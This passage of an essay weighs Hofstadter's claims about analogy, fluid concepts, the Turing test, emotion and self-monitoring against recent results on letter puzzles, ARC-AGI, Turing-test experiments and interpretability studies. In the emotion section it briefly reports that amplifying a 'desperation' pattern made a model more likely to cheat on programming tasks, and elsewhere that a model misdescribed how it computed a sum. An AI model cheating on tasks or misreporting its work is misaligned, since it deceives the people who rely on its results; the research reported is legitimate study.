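Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). To find the letter two places along in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to count through the list, and models of the time counted badly. GPT-4 did much better when it could run code to do the counting. People also found this version hard, scoring 51.5 per cent.

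This was a fair defence of the models' ability to see the relation, but it did not show whether they could do the whole task alone. By 2026 the best ones did very well. Long and colleagues tested models on Webb's shuffled alphabet with six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, sorting it or repairing a wrong letter. For example, if the alphabet runs m, q, a, t, z and mqa becomes mqt, then qat should become qaz. Each model received 600 puzzles with neighbouring letters and 600 with letters two places apart. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the earlier human score.

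| Solver | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |
| People, in Webb's study | – | 51.5 |

The 2024 results are therefore out of date for the strongest models, though not for all models. Repairing a sequence was particularly hard, and Qwen3.8-27B succeeded only 3 per cent of the time when the letters were two places apart. The study used a single shuffled alphabet, so it provides little evidence about others.

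Each of these puzzles also has one correct answer, which a solver can reach by finding the rule and applying it carefully. Hofstadter was most interested in cases like the xyz puzzle, where the rule fails and the solver must decide what "the same thing" would now mean. GPT-5.4's score is therefore strong evidence that a network can apply a relation to unfamiliar material, but weaker evidence that it can identify when to replace a concept with a related one.

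### ARC-AGI and more distant analogies

ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019, comes closer. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, works out the rule that turns each input into its output, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) likens the tasks to two-dimensional Copycat problems.

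The best score in the ARC Prize competition on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, according to Hamza Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Four teams passed 85 per cent on puzzles the organizers had kept private. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the solver into small games without stating the rules or the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, which lets it carry forward notes of its own choosing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With an adapter for OpenAI's own system, it scored 99.9 per cent, EconoTimes reported in October 2026.

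Memory probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels of one game when it could keep its previous reasoning and compress it if it grew too long. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

Simon Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several copies of a language model separately write and test small programs that might perform the change, and the system then inspects and revises their answers. Frieder's system develops rival interpretations side by side, whereas Copycat, which also explores many possibilities, builds only one interpretation at a time because Hofstadter thought people do.

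ARCANA is a set of 200 grid puzzles based on more distant analogies. In one, teal cells stand for ice and red cells for hot water. When ice touches hot water, both turn into cold water, shown in blue, and the number of cells stays the same. Chen and colleagues found that students reliably solved such puzzles and that a range of language models did worse. The models then solved several more with a method based partly on Copycat's slippages. Some of the gap may come from how the models perceive the grids, since showing them pictures instead of tables of numbers helped with certain puzzles. The puzzles also vary in how natural they are, and only one of six participants solved the one based on Kepler's second law.

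### Whether fluidity needed his architecture

In 1995 Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote that neural networks had no counterpart to slippage, Copycat's jump from the core of one concept to the core of another. Each concept in Copycat has a definite core, like a city's official limits, surrounded by a halo of related concepts. In a typical network, a concept was a diffuse pattern with no core to jump from. Copycat's Slipnet also changed shape to suit a puzzle and returned to normal afterwards, whereas a network that adapted by changing its weights had no normal state to return to.

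Large language models avoid both objections. Hofstadter and Mitchell allowed that a name attached to a diffuse region could serve as a core, and a language model has a name for almost everything. It also adapts to a puzzle without changing its weights. The text it is given changes its internal activity, and the change does not carry over to a new conversation.

Language models may resemble people in a way that Copycat does not. People find it easier to go through the alphabet forwards than backwards, but Copycat's designers left this tendency out. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a test of two small models on changes such as abc to abd and bcd to acd. After two examples, both models could usually replace a letter with its successor. Replacing a letter with its predecessor was much harder, and a Gemma model got the changed letter right only 23.6 per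 cent of the time.

Hofstadter's claim that concepts must be fluid has held up, but only in the sense that no one has produced humanlike understanding from concepts with fixed, sharp boundaries. The systems that come closest use representations that shift with context. They have no Slipnet, codelets or temperature that tracks their own progress, so solving Hofstadter's kind of puzzle did not require the architecture he proposed. It is harder to tell whether they let concepts slip for the reasons people do, because nearly all the tests count correct answers and very few measure which of several defensible answers a model prefers.

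## Conversation, emotion, self-watching and the date of human-level AI

Conversation is a broader test of flexibility than letter puzzles, because an interrogator can raise any subject. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if an interrogator, exchanging typed messages with the machine and a person, can't tell which is which. In Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), Sandy, a philosophy student, defends the test against Chris, a physics student, and Pat, a biology student.

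Most of the claims judged below are Sandy's. In his postscript to the 1985 book, Hofstadter endorsed the test in his own voice, calling himself an "unabashed pusher" of it as a working definition of what it would mean for a machine to think. He did not repeat Sandy's claim that anything that passes it is conscious.

### The Nicolai hoax

The postscript also describes how badly the test can go. In 1983 students at the University of Kansas invited Hofstadter to try Nicolai, which they said was a conversational program the Army was developing nearby. Three students were actually typing the replies downstairs. Hofstadter expected to expose Nicolai easily and spent about an hour jumping from subject to subject. It defined feet as "12.0 inches" and replied that information about arms was classified. When he asked how many letters there are in an ordinary envelope, it counted the letters in the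 phrase and answered 18. But it also remembered, several exchanges later, that he had promised to tell it his last name. Each time it did well, he thought of a simple trick that could explain the answer. He saw through the hoax only after Nicolai recommended *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as a book about sex.

One of them, Howard Darsche, had played Nicolai for the class a few days earlier without pretending to be mechanical. He described the night sky as "dark purple with stars", but none of his classmates suspected that a person was answering. Everyone had expected a program and explained away the evidence against it. A judge who expects a person can similarly mistake a program for one.

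Hofstadter suggested a more revealing version of the test, in which the interrogator sees every keystroke as it happens. A machine would then have to imitate a person's typing errors, second thoughts and hesitations as well as their finished sentences.

### Passing the five-minute test

Pat imagines tests lasting a minute, five minutes or an hour, and Sandy seriously doubts that any program of 1981 could survive five minutes with a sophisticated interrogator. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the five-minute version for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. Students and people recruited online played 1,023 games.

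When Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person who knew internet culture, interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. The rate was 56 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 with the same instructions and 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 without them. For ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements into questions, it was 23 per cent.

A perfect imitation of a person would be chosen about half the time. GPT-4.5 was chosen more often, so it seemed more human to the judges than the real people did. The result depended on the judges as well as the model. Many of them made small talk, and a typical game had only eight messages. Sandy admits that a program could fool anyone in a quick or shallow test. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor set a much harder standard in 2002, when they bet on whether a machine would pass by 2029. Under their rules, three judges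 each interview every candidate for two hours.

Sandy's claim that a program can't pass by looking up stored sentences has held up. Parry, a 1970s program that imitated a paranoid patient, did work this way, and it fooled several psychiatrists. But it steered away from most topics, and an ordinary conversation branches too quickly. Suppose an interrogator has just 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, and the program needs a stored reply for every possible conversation so far:

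4 turns: 1,000⁴ = 10¹² replies
30 turns: 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ replies

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Llama 3.1's 405 billion weights fit in less than a terabyte, and the model generates its replies one token at a time.

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that the Turing test fails as a definition even though the lookup machine is impossible to build, because the machine is conceivable and would pass without any intelligence. This is a good objection to defining thought by conversation alone, but a judge facing a real machine can safely ignore it.

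### Emotion and consciousness

Sandy believes that emotions are an automatic by-product of the ability to think. When Chris imagines a machine that makes complex decisions and feels nothing, Sandy replies that any intelligence needs priorities, because it has to notice some things and ignore others. Interest, in Sandy's view, is a mass of small unconscious biases, and enough of them add up to desires. Sandy also argues that a large enough organization of feelingless calculations has to be described on another level, in terms of beliefs and wishes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance.

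The first reply shows that a thinking machine needs priorities, but not that having them feels like anything. Sandy accepts this about chess programs, which weigh one move against another but, in Sandy's view, have no feelings. The second reply is stronger because it makes emotion depend on how the calculations are organized, but it leaves open which kinds of organization are enough for emotion.

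Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such organization in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions and identified a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. These patterns affected the model's behavior. For example, strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks.

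So something like emotion does influence the model's decisions, as Sandy would expect. But the model learned from text written by people, and it can't predict what an angry or frightened person will write without representing anger and fear in some way. It may have picked up these patterns from that text rather than from thinking as such, so Sandy's claim that thought brings emotion is still open. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train an equally capable system on material with no trace of emotion.

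Sandy also says that to be conscious, a machine needs a flexible model of itself as well as a model of the world. Sandy would start to believe there was "someone in there" when a program looked at itself from the outside and tried to work out why it had acted as it did.

Language models now explain their own behaviour, though not always correctly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. People also give confident but mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision, so the error doesn't prove that the model isn't conscious.

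Lindsey tried a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activity pattern for a concept, added it to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It almost never reported one when Lindsey had added nothing. The model has some unreliable access to its own internal states. However, a system could report its states accurately without experiencing them. There is no agreed test for experience, which also leaves open Sandy's claim that whatever passes the Turing test is conscious.

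### Bodies, mistakes and machines that people grow

Early in the conversation, Sandy says that a machine's inability to tap-dance has no bearing on whether it can think. Later, Sandy predicts that intelligent machines will soon have rudimentary vision and hearing and will need to move around and explore. The prediction has been partly right. The leading models accept pictures and speech, although these abilities took decades. But the models converse and prove theorems without a body, though a humanlike mind might still need one.

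Pat expects computers to make fewer mistakes as they get smarter. Sandy expects more, because smarter machines will take on messier problems and have to rely on imperfect models of the world, as weather programs do. A program can run flawlessly and still predict the wrong weather. ChatGPT made a similar error in a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4. Hofstadter described it to the interviewer Amy Jo Kim in the 2023 podcast *Doug Hofstadter*. The claim that smarter machines will still err has held up. However, newer models usually do better on the same task, so they make more mistakes only in the sense that people give them harder work.

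Sandy also says that people will have designed intelligent machines and built them "or grown them", and that people will collectively understand them even if no single person does. This has partly held up. "Grown" describes deep learning well, but collective understanding has been much harder to achieve. Engineers understand the training procedure in full, but not how the resulting weights produce a particular answer. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team was shifting its focus away from fully explaining networks because this had proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text was going better, but the team did not yet trust it as a main line of defence.

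### Noticing a rut

In "On the Seeming Paradox of Mechanizing Creativity", Hofstadter argues that a creative program has to notice when it is repeating itself. As a counterexample, he quotes Dean Wooldridge's account of the digger wasp *Sphex*, which leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, checks inside, and then comes out to drag the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. On one occasion she did this forty times. Hofstadter called this failure to notice repetition "sphexishness" and proposed that consciousness is simply the highest possible degree of its opposite.

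The wasp is a poor example, but the argument about programs doesn't depend on it. Keijzer (2013) pointed out that the cricket test gave ambiguous results, that writers have kept ignoring this, and that the test concerns a very minor part of the wasp's behaviour.

Hofstadter's own Copycat program was quite sphexish. On the xyz puzzle, it hit the dead end at z nine times per run on average, and sometimes twenty or thirty times, according to *Metacat* (Marshall, 1999), a dissertation Hofstadter supervised. Copycat kept no record of its failures, so after breaking up its interpretation it often rebuilt the same structures.

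Marshall's program, Metacat, adds a record of important events called the Temporal Trace. Codelets search it for patterns much as they search the letters. Metacat also represents the main ideas behind an interpretation as "themes", such as the idea that two letters have opposite positions in the alphabet. Each theme has an activation between −100 and +100. When Metacat detects that it keeps hitting the same obstacle, it can push the themes responsible below zero, which makes the codelets less likely to build the same interpretation again. It also stores its answers with their themes, so it can compare them and explain why they differ.

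Early language models had the same weakness as Copycat. In 2019 Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed that GPT-2 often got stuck repeating a phrase if it always chose the most likely continuation. Engineers broke these loops by making word choice partly random or penalizing repetition. Later models learned to do some of this themselves. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct answers, had begun to stop partway through a problem and reconsider its approach, though nobody had written a component like the Temporal Trace for it.

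It is less clear how much self-watching an original discovery requires. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, concerns maps made from polynomials, such as:

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

This map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches small areas, is 1 everywhere, and the map has a polynomial inverse, (u, v) → (u − v², v). According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map has such an inverse whenever its determinant is a nonzero constant. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discussed an example, found with Anthropic's model Fable, that disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions. He noted that the example is extremely quick to check and that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. We can't tell from the finished formula how often the model noticed it was stuck and changed its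 approach.

Models have done worse at ordinary research. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. A program that watches itself poorly would behave this way. Models may do better in mathematics because a proposed counterexample either works or doesn't, whereas a report's author has to notice that it is unoriginal without such a clear test.

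Hofstadter's claim that a mind must watch itself has held up in the weak sense that no one has built a humanlike mind without this ability. Training models to reconsider their own reasoning has also helped them with hard problems. His proposal that consciousness is nothing more than the opposite of sphexishness remains unresolved.

### How Hofstadter changed his mind

Sandy gives no date but says human-level intelligence is probably a long way off, because the brain is too complicated for anyone to duplicate in the foreseeable future. Much later, Hofstadter told Kim he had once expected that anything even remotely like a human mind would take hundreds of years to appear. He had pictured machines approaching human intelligence without ever surpassing it.

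He was already having doubts about this picture in Quartz's *Q&A* (2017), where he said that the victories of Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo had made him wonder whether machines' abilities would pass humans' and keep rising. But he still saw no understanding in the systems of the day, such as Google Translate, which had turned a German sentence about a maid bringing in the soup into "The maid entered the soup."

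He expanded on this in "The Shallowness of Google Translate", which *The Atlantic* published in January 2018. One of his tests was an English passage about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned rather than the owner, so Google Translate wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't show whose car is whose. A translator who pictures the couple notices this at once and finds another way to mark the difference.

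Hofstadter was just as critical of GPT-3 in *The Economist* in June 2022. He and David Bender had asked it nonsensical questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3's answer was October 2016. Hofstadter took such answers as evidence that it had no idea what it was saying. Other people found that GPT-3 could identify many such questions if the prompt warned it to expect nonsense. His examples therefore showed a real flaw in the model's default behavior, but not the limit of what it could do.

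A year later he had changed his mind. He told Kim that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time, and that the new chatbots' words did this to a great extent. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the machines were. The step from thinking to consciousness is the weakest, because it assumes the connection that Chris questions in the dialogue.

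Activity flows through a language model in only one direction, a design called feed-forward. Hofstadter also said he would never have expected deep thinking to come from such a network, and that this showed he had been naive.

The usual reply is that a model also takes its own output as input, which restores the loop. A 100-layer network computes each token in 100 sequential steps. If it writes 1,000 tokens before answering, the sequence can reach 100,000 steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023, under standard assumptions, that writing intermediate steps lets transformers solve kinds of problems that they can't solve in a single pass.

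The loop carries little information per token. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice can send at most log₂(100,000), or about 17, bits back to the first layer. Later tokens can also draw on the internal activity for earlier ones, but results from the last layer can reach the first only through the text. This is more like a person rereading notes than like the dense feedback between regions of the brain. Hofstadter was right about the direction of activity within the network, but he was surprised because he overlooked what the network can do when it reads its own output.

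Hofstadter was still afraid in June 2025. When Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, asked whether an explosion of machine intelligence was coming, he called it very possible. He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and accelerates. He also recalled an essay from about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether people should count their machine successors as "us". A few years after writing it, he had changed the year to 2093, and he now wondered whether it should be 2033, though he would not give Horgan a time frame.

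Sandy's undated forecast has partly held up. Human-level intelligence was a long way off in 1981, and more than thirty years passed before deep learning changed the outlook. But Sandy's reason was wrong, since engineers produced fluent conversation and original mathematics without duplicating a brain. Hofstadter's own estimate of hundreds of years has been overturned.
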